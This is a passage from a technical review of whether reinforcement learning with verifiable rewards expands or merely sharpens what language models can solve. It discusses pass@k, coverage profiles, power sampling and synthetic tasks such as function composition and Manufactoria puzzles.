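The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from q, and a larger β makes moving cheaper. The solution is

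π*(y) = q(y) × e^(βR(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Every correct response is now e^β/Z times as likely as before, and this factor is at least 1. If the base model's success probability was c, the new one is

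e^β × c / (1 − c + e^β × c)

Training multiplies the odds of success by e^β. If e^β is 100, a success probability of 50% becomes 99%, 1% becomes 50%, and 0.01% becomes 1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that pass@k cannot fall at any k. Coverage at a fixed budget can grow, since the chance of solving the hardest of these three problems within 256 samples rises from 2.5% to 92%.

Shrinkage must therefore come from something in real training that the ideal omits. Real training uses only a few sampled responses to each problem instead of the whole distribution, and it updates the same weights for every problem.

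### How a rare solution can disappear

Zhou builds an explanation from these two differences. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01, and training samples a group of eight responses each time it visits the problem. A group contains no correct response 92% of the time, and the problem then provides no learning signal for GRPO. On average, the first success comes after about 13 visits. With p = 0.002, it comes after about 63.

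When every response in a group is wrong, training doesn't reward any of them, but updates on easier problems still shift the shared weights and make the model's responses less varied. If these changes make a rare correct solution even rarer before training has sampled it often enough, the model may never recover it.

In the extreme case, training turns each problem into one that the model either always or never solves. Zhou assumes that the model ends up always solving problems whose p started above some threshold and never solving those that started below it. A problem that falls from p = 0.01 to zero lowers its pass@1 by one percentage point and its pass@256 by 92 points. A few such problems can cause a crossover even while average accuracy rises.

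Three Reasoning Gym tasks in Wu and colleagues' data look like this extreme case. On counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt, 30% with two and 30% with 1,024. The base model rose from 4% to 40% over the same range. On family relationships, ProRL solved 86% of the questions at every budget from 2 to 512, while the base model reached 96%. On raising numbers to powers, ProRL stayed at 90% from 8 attempts onward, while the base model solved every question within 32. More attempts hardly helped ProRL because it solved nearly every question either at once or not at all. This pattern fits Zhou's account but doesn't prove it. In the powers task, for instance, a fixed error in number format could produce the same flat curve.

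### Testing where the losses fall

If the account is right, losses should occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Zhou tested this with the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, sorting 3,000 problems into four bands by the model's p: easy (above 0.6), reachable (0.1 to 0.6), boundary (about 0.002 to 0.1) and out of reach (below that). After GRPO, pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points across three training runs.

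Zhou then tried to prevent the losses by anchoring. For each training problem, the method draws eight responses from the original base model. If at least one is correct, it applies GRPO as usual; otherwise, it replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model on that problem. Boundary coverage stayed about level, and pass@256 on the main test set was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 also rose, from 25.1% with GRPO to 29.0%.

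Single runs of simpler remedies gave smaller improvements.

| Change to GRPO | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Penalty for drift on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Reward for varied responses | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Anchoring a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Leaving out the problems that anchoring would protect | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchoring problems with no base success | 28.8% | 73.2% |

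Leaving the hard problems out of training achieved over 40% of anchoring's improvement in pass@256, so part of anchoring's benefit may come from not training on those problems rather than from limiting how much the model changes.

The numbers behind these results are inconsistent, which weakens what would otherwise be strong support. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, yet a table of totals lists only 201 losses across all bands. Losing 654 problems, 22% of the whole set, would lower overall pass@256 by much more than the reported drop of less than one point, unless training gained almost as many elsewhere. The first GRPO run's pass@1 and pass@256 also match the figures Yue and colleagues published to the decimal on both test sets, although the two studies used different batch sizes and numbers of training steps. Independent runs would almost never agree so exactly.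 Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the account is a plausible hypothesis that needs other evidence.

Yue and colleagues found that RLVR raised the number of Minerva problems with accuracy near 100% and lowered the number with accuracy around 10% or 20%, but also raised the number with no correct response. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tracked individual questions and found that accuracy tended to hold steady or improve on those the model already solved often. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on training questions with no success before RLVR, and by 0.6 points on those with one to four successes. Some questions with a small initial chance of success became less likely to be solved.

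*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tested the effect of removing easy problems from training. As its model trained, the share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the training went to problems with little left to learn. One experiment skipped any problem the model currently solved at least six times out of eight. This raised final pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.2% on OlympiadBench and from 77.9% to 80.8% on Minerva, close to the base model's 78.5% and 80.9%. Pass@1 fell by 0.6 points on OlympiadBench and 3.9 on Minerva. The experiment supports Zhou's claim that updates on well-solved problems reduce coverage of other problems, and it does not rely on the doubtful counts.

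### Training only on hard problems

If updates on easy problems reduce coverage, training on hard ones might expand it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* tested this with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers ran GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems and discarded those that the trained model still never solved. They sorted the rest by accuracy and trained new copies of the original model on either the easy or the hard ones. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

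| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems clearly preserved coverage better than training on easy ones. The model trained on hard problems solved about seven more problems than the base model on OlympiadBench and one more on MATH-500, but these gains are too small, and come from too few training runs (one), to count as expansion. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard problems again reduced coverage less than training on the full set, but pass@128 on OlympiadBench still fell from 61.0% to 57.8%.

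When the researchers extended the hard-problem training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 and accuracy on MATH-500 fell, but pass@128 rose steadily on the problems that the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve hard problems while losing the ability to solve easier ones. It would solve some of the previously unsolved problems by chance, but chance alone would not make pass@128 on them keep rising with training.

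The paper attributes this trade-off to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. In a small experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Further training on the common digits reduced coverage. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage in this way.

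They also found that RLVR changes language models very little. For the four RLVR models tested, a linear approximation around the starting weights predicted the trained model's token probabilities almost exactly, with a KL divergence of at most 0.125. For two models trained by SFT, the divergence was more than 12. A model that stays this close to its starting point can readily improve on problems that suit what it already knows, but needs much longer training to learn the others.

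This would help explain why expansion appears more often on unfamiliar puzzles than on mathematics tests. The base model can solve few puzzles of a new kind, so there are few that it could lose the ability to solve during training.

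## Checking the trained model's solutions against the base model's probabilities

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model missed in every sample, researchers can compute how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solution. This takes one pass per response and no further sampling, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write.

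### Perplexity

The usual score is perplexity. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as coin tosses.

Yue and colleagues picked two problems from the 2024 AIME at random and generated 16 responses to each from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 from its RLVR-trained version. They then measured the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's own responses. They concluded that all the reasoning paths the trained model uses already exist in the base model's distribution.

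Two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. They were also not the kind in dispute, because the base model had solved every problem on that exam that the trained model solved. Low perplexity is also not evidence of sound reasoning. A response that keeps repeating one sentence has very low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict.

Wu and colleagues examined the disputed cases more directly by sorting problems into lost, gained and unsolved. They computed the perplexity of solutions written by two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under ProRL and under the distilled model it started from. The table gives the results for OlympiadBench.

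| Problems | DeepSeek-R1's solutions, base | DeepSeek-R1's solutions, ProRL | Sonnet 4's solutions, base | Sonnet 4's solutions, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in training | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Gained in training | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Solved by neither | 1.62 | 1.94 | 5.98 | 9.55 |

Training made the outside solutions less likely on the lost problems and more likely on the gained ones, which is evidence that these changes were real. However, the middle row covers very few problems, because ProRL gained fewer than ten across all six mathematics sets.

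In the same data, no level of perplexity separates the problems the base model can solve from those it can't. DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the gained problems, which the base model had never solved, had a perplexity of 1.41. That is lower than the 1.70 for Sonnet 4's solutions to the lost problems of the 2024 AIME, which the base model had solved. The base model learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so it probably predicts that model's style well even when it can't solve the problem.

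### The probability of a whole response

The probability of a response is its perplexity raised to the power −T, where T is its length in tokens. A 5,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 therefore has a probability of about 10^−396. The base model's own typical responses can be just as improbable, so a probability this low doesn't show that a response is out of its reach. If the base model's entropy averages 0.18 nats per token, its responses typically have a perplexity of e^0.18, or about 1.2. There are roughly 10^396 such responses of this length, so each one is improbable even though the model usually produces one of them.

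The base model may therefore still be able to solve a problem even if it gives one particular solution a tiny probability. A low perplexity doesn't show that it can, because an average over thousands of tokens can hide one very unlikely token that the solution depends on. Suppose one step needs a token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. In a 5,000-token response, that token raises the perplexity only from 1.2 to 1.203. If every correct solution needs the same step, the base model solves the problem at most once in a million attempts on average.

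The relevant quantity is the success probability p, the total probability of all the correct responses. If each has a probability of 10^−396, then p is 1% when there are 10^394 of them and one in ten billion when there are 10^386. Perplexity is the same in both cases, and nobody can count the correct responses, but sampling can estimate p without listing them.

### The coverage profile

Comparing the probabilities that two models give to the same response is more informative than looking at one of them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, base a measure on this comparison. Let π be a source of good responses and q the model under study. Their coverage profile is

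Cov_N = the chance that a response y drawn from π has π(y)/q(y) ≥ N

Despite the name, a high value is bad, because it means q assigns many of the good responses less than 1/N of the probability π assigns them.

If π is the trained model and q the base model, the same ratio, π/q, gives a lower limit on the base model's p. Suppose a share s of the trained model's responses to a problem are correct and have a ratio below N. The base model gives each of these responses at least 1/N of the probability that the trained model does, so p is at least s/N. With s = 0.5 and N = 100, the base model solves the problem at least 0.5% of the time and has at least a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples.

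This test can prove that a solution was within the base model's reach but not that it was out of reach, because the base model may be able to solve the problem another way. The test is also weak for long responses, because the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's is multiplied across tokens. If the trained model gives each token 1.01 times the probability that the base model does, the ratio is about 390 after 600 tokens and 4 × 10^21 after 5,000. A change in wording alone can have this effect.

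Chen, Huang and colleagues connect the profile to Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With a perfect verifier, its success rate is pass@N. They prove that, with about N samples, Best-of-N falls short of π by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. This can hold exactly only for the hardest tasks, because on a particular task q may succeed with responses that π never writes.

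They also relate the profile to the KL divergence of q from π, which is the average of log π(y)/q(y) over responses from π:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

The bound is not very useful for long responses, because the divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. Even if the divergence is only 5, N must be about 60,000 before the formula guarantees that π's responses are half covered.

Their main theorem explains why pretrained models can have good coverage anyway. A model fitted by next-token prediction can achieve a good coverage profile from far less data than it needs for a low divergence, and the amount needed for coverage doesn't depend directly on response length. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights matches the data exactly. For example, if one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the data but is missing from the training set, the fitted model may give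 it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, but only 0.1% of the responses are uncovered.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than the divergence did when N was large. In most settings nobody can compute the coverage profile, because the probabilities under the true data distribution are unknown. A comparison before and after RLVR doesn't have this problem, since both models give a probability for any response.

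### A formal definition of sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses "sharpening" to mean shifting probability toward the responses in which the model is already most confident, without a verifier. This differs from the other sense of the term, raising p on problems that a model sometimes solves. In the paper's main version, confidence is the log probability of the whole response. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ.

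That response can be hard to find. If its probability under the base model is q*, drawing it once takes 1/q* samples on average. The coverage coefficient is the average of 1/q* over prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. A simple method that draws many responses per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most likely one nearly achieves this minimum. Because the coefficient can be extremely large for long responses, they also define a looser version that accepts responses close to the most likely one.

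Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can also provably escape this limit when the model has a suitable structure. In one simplified class of models, what the algorithm learns from one response carries over to others, so it can find responses that plain sampling would need exponentially many attempts to draw. A low probability under the base model is therefore not an absolute barrier, even in theory. However, standard GRPO samples only from the current model and has no such exploration mechanism.

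Sharpening in this sense improves accuracy only if more probable responses are more often correct. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on reasoning and knowledge tasks and found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones for every model on every task. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 responses was more accurate than ordinary sampling in every case. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses grew, partly because the most probable responses could be short ones with no reasoning.

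The theory also gives a formula for the sharpened distribution. If the reward is the log probability of a response under the base model q, and a penalty with weight w limits drift from q, the best new distribution is proportional to q^(1 + 1/w). The boost depends only on how likely the response already was, not on whether it is correct, unlike in ideal training with a verifier.

### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

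If RLVR only sharpens the base model in this sense, the base model should be able to reach the same accuracy without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing responses from the power distribution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to q^α. They used α = 4, which corresponds to w = 1/3 above.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token's probability distribution separately, without regard to what can follow. Suppose a response has two tokens. If the first token is A, only one continuation is possible, and if it is B, two are equally likely.

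| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its only continuation | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B, then the first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B, then the second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |

At low temperature the model usually samples B, because B is the more likely first token. The power distribution gives A more probability, since A leads to the most likely complete response.

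Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require adding up q^α over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probability of two responses:

1. The base model extends the response by a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the base model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
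3. The algorithm computes [q(new)/q(old)]^α, multiplied by the chance of rewriting the new text into the old one and divided by the chance of the reverse. It accepts the new text with this probability, or always if the result exceeds 1.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, it moves on to the next block, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

No verifier is involved. The table compares the results with those of GRPO, which Karan and Du ran on the MATH training problems. The two Qwen models were only pretrained, while the Phi model was instruction-tuned. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems written to test Codex.

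| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

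On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 86% to 87% of GRPO's gain for the Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, which means that much of the gain required no special algorithm. The Phi results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

Power sampling also produced more varied samples than GRPO. Its pass@k on MATH-500 was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

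Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average response of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation for responses of many blocks. A 679-token response has four, and adding them up individually gives about 14 times. The multiple grows with length, to about 40 for a response of 3,072 tokens. They compare the computation to one pass of GRPO training, but the method repeats this computation for every question, while training is done once.

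Later samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy similar to the original method's at 7 to 40 times the speed, and the method in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

### What a match does and doesn't show

When power sampling matches a trained model, the base model's probabilities contain enough information to produce the gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that sharpening could explain the gain, but it doesn't show that the trained model solves the same problems or reaches its answers in the same way. Sharpening was already the likely explanation on MATH-500, because the base model can solve nearly every problem in it with enough samples.

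A failure to match doesn't prove expansion either, because the power distribution can favor the wrong answer. Suppose a model has 60 responses that reach the right answer, each with a probability of 1%, so p is 60%. One wrong response has a probability of 10%, and 30 others have 1% each. With α = 4, the 10% response receives 99% of the probability and p falls to 0.6%. Training with a verifier would have raised p. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) makes the related point that pass@k measures whether a correct response is reachable, but not how probability is spread over lines of reasoning and answers.

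*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that a simpler method, choosing the likeliest of several ordinary responses, often matched or beat Power-SMC. With a pretrained Qwen model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the simpler method scored 32.2% and Power-SMC scored 28.0%. The paper also found that pass@k generally fell as α rose, although mild sharpening with α = 1.5 raised it.

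### Replications on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeated the comparison with α = 4 on three pairs of base and trained models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the difference from the original result comes from the baseline, which in this comparison was sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's recovery for the Qwen models would also drop, to between 61% and 70%, if it were measured from their low-temperature scores.

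On the AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. Greedy decoding, in the table, means always choosing the most probable token.

| Pretrained model and exam | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
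| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The sampler may be part of the reason. The replication divided responses of up to 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks, so each block was 512 tokens instead of 192, but it kept ten rounds per block, which may be too few to get close to the power distribution. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% with ordinary sampling to 22% with this sampler, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

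Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few positions where the model is uncertain, so the original algorithm wastes computation by choosing positions at random. But accuracy on the AIME still didn't improve when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* restricted the sampler to positions where the base and trained models were predicted to differ most.

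In another experiment, the pretrained Qwen3-4B wrote each response, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, the trained model's token was used. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", gave 13.2%. Forcing that word and using the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%. Most of the gain beyond the first word's effect therefore came from which tokens the trained model chose, rather than from taking the most probable token instead of sampling.

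These mixed responses show why it is hard to use a text's probability to judge what a model can reach. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so a score averaged over the whole response would largely reflect its own writing. But on 19 problems that the base model had missed in all 16 attempts, the successful responses contained an average of 239 borrowed tokens that changed the text. None was the base model's first choice, so it gave each a probability of at most one half, and the product of 239 such probabilities is below 10^−71. About three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and the base model might have reached the same answers in its own words. With 512 samples per problem, the estimated pass@256 was 61.6% for the base model, 61.4% for the trained model and 67.5% for the mixture.

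## Testing on tasks built to start at zero, and on tool-using agents

Public benchmarks can't show whether a trained model's solution is new, because nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. If a base model fails a problem in all 256 attempts and its RLVR version then solves it, the solution may still have been in the pretraining data, and RLVR may only have made it easier to retrieve.

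Some researchers therefore create their own problems. They invent a task that the pretraining data could not have covered, test which of the required skills the base model already has, and confirm that the model's pass@k on the task is near zero before training. The Reasoning Gym puzzles on which ProRL improved most meet only part of this standard, because nobody controlled what its base model had learned about them.

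### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what short Python functions do to a string of letters. They wrote 25 functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't infer what a function does from its name. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and higher levels nest more functions. For example, if a Level 2 problem removes vowels and then reverses the string, "table" becomes "tbl" and then "lbt".

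Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a function's definition and a string, and worked out the output. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. It thus learned to apply all 25 functions by name, but only one at a time. This fine-tuned model is the base model in the comparison.

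In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden and the model trained on up to 50,000 problems. One version used reinforcement learning with a reward for the right output. Another used rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The researchers trained the model on combinations of functions from one set and tested it on combinations from a separate set, with 256 test problems at each level.

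| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised Level 4 accuracy from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at once. Knowing the individual functions was not enough. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right, so it would have solved roughly 81% of the Level 2 problems if it had applied two in a row.

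At Levels 1 and 2, where the base model often succeeded when given many attempts, its pass@k caught up with the trained model's as k grew. At higher levels, the gap widened with k. At Level 5, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

Yuan and colleagues interpret the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill. But a gap can also widen when training only makes a very rare success less rare, so the result shows expansion only at a budget of about a thousand samples, which is already generous.

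Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the responses to Level 3 problems by type of mistake. In more than half of its failures, the base model ignored the nesting, for instance by working out one function and stopping. After RL on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

This result may have a less impressive explanation. The base model had just been trained in two rounds on more than 100,000 examples that required it to apply one function and then answer. That may have taught it to stop early, in which case RL partly undid a habit the experiment had created. A useful control would be to give the original Llama model the function definitions and test it on nested functions.

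A second experiment makes habit less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers also taught a model the basics of Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. That model solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Without any RL on Countdown, it solved about 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs of string functions. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely. These figures are averages over single attempts, so they show that the training transfers to Countdown but not that it extends the model's reach there.

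### Escaping from zero reward

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the base model could already solve some of the training problems, so RL had successes to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested a harder case using DELTA, a collection of generated programming problems. Some families of problems in DELTA are so hard for the base model that GRPO gets no learning signal.

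The main experiment used Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots, each carrying a strip of colored tape. Players have only two kinds of component. One removes the color at the front of the tape and routes the robot by that color, and the other adds a color to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither the programs nor the puzzles could have been in the pretraining data. The prompt explains the language in full.

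In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly the robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had a pass@128 of zero. It failed at least 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, so its average success probability was very probably below 0.023%.

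Sun and colleagues tried three rewards.

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test case, the model learned nothing, because every response in every group failed.
- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Hardly any of its programs passed every test.
- With the partial reward as a warm-up, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, the model eventually solved the whole family.

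The warm-up works because it only has to raise the chance of a fully correct program slightly above zero. Each training step samples 16 responses to each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. If 0.1% of programs pass every test, about half the steps include at least one that does, and GRPO can reinforce it. Even so, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and pass@k on the test puzzles reached 100%. Sun and colleagues call this rise grokking, after a similar delayed jump in supervised training. They saw it again with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same family of puzzles.

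This is the strongest evidence that RLVR can expand what a model solves. The change from 0% at 128 attempts to 100% is far too large to be noise, no stronger model supplied solutions, and luck rarely produces a program that passes a full set of tests. However, the 100 test puzzles come from one template, so the model probably discovered a single method for detecting patterns that solves them all.

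The search also took a lot of compute. A run of 1,000 steps samples 768,000 programs and takes 16 H100 processors about three days. The base model might have produced a correct program in that many attempts, but it would have to repeat the search for each new puzzle, while the trained model can apply what it learned right away.

The recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, where the partial reward rose a little but the rate of complete success stayed at zero. Training on easier families first can replace the warm-up, but only if they involve a similar idea. Training on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete success on HAS, while training on a family of about the same difficulty that treats the tape as a number did not.

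Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning transfers to new problems. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems about simulating balls bouncing inside moving polygons, then tested it on variations of them.

| Test problems | Fully correct after RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
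| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| A different kind of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | near 0% |

The base model scored near zero on the combined problems. After training, the model could merge two pieces of simulation code it had practiced separately, but it failed where the problem called for a different approach. These are single-attempt scores, so some of the gains could be sharpening.

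### Controlling what pretraining contained

Both experiments start from models whose pretraining only their developers can inspect. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models. They trained each one on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve.

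They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A response counted as correct only if it included every step of the reference solution with the right value, which rules out nearly all lucky answers. The models had also learned the solution format in pretraining, so RL could not improve their results much by teaching it.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it trained on. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the base model sometimes succeeded within 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations, or with 17 to 20, made little progress, because the model already solved the easier ones and got too few rewards on the harder ones.

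The improvement at 15 to 20 operations matters most because RL had almost no successes to reinforce on problems that long. It reinforced successes that the base model could already produce on shorter problems, and the benefit spread to the longer ones through the shared weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the dispute were studying different problems. RL sharpens existing abilities where pretraining was thorough, and it expands what the model can do where pretraining left room and the training problems are just within reach.

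Another experiment varied the stories in which the arithmetic appears, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations for one kind of story but only two-operation problems for the other. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

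The paper also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage in which the model learns from worked solutions to problems like those RL will use. Some mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The two were meant to use equal computation, but by the paper's own conversion formula, 100 steps of RL are equivalent to about 2.1 billion tokens, while full mid-training used 1 billion.

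The models were tiny, and each problem had a single reference solution, so the 1% threshold shouldn't be applied to large models. The more general finding, that RL needs some initial success to build on, fits the DELTA results well.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled pretraining in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, where the task was to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. The researchers could see what the model had learned by checking every rewrite. It first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts and reuse them. Rejection fine-tuning plateaued and produced many invalid shortcuts.

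They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, the model reached compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. Because it did sometimes produce them before training, some of this effect counts as sharpening at a budget of 1,024 attempts.

### When composition does and doesn't appear

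Training on separate skills usually doesn't teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), which introduced the mathematics problems of that name, trained models on pairs of skills in isolation. The models often exceeded 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they failed because the training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model trained on single functions also failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks does improve the individual skills. Training on separate skills did help models combine them in the bouncing-ball problems, perhaps because two pieces of code are easier to join than two mathematical ideas.

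A more serious conflict concerns whether RL can teach composition from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five led to large improvements when the earlier fine-tuning data included chains of two, but the same RL led to no improvement when that data included only single problems, even though the model had every skill it needed. The paper notes the tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no combinations in its fine-tuning.

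The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the RL problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their base model sometimes solved. *Select and Improve* used only chains of three or more, and a model that had never practiced chaining probably almost never earned a reward on those. If so, adding chains of two to that paper's RL data should remove the disagreement.

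Even when RL teaches a model to compose skills, the model learns some compositions more reliably than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. RL taught models to handle more numbers and new tree shapes, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes that were no deeper than the shapes they had mastered. A single composition score would hide these differences between tree shapes.

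The idea also improves accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models already solved many of the chains without this training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it expanded the set of problems they could solve.

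### Does composing known skills count as expansion?

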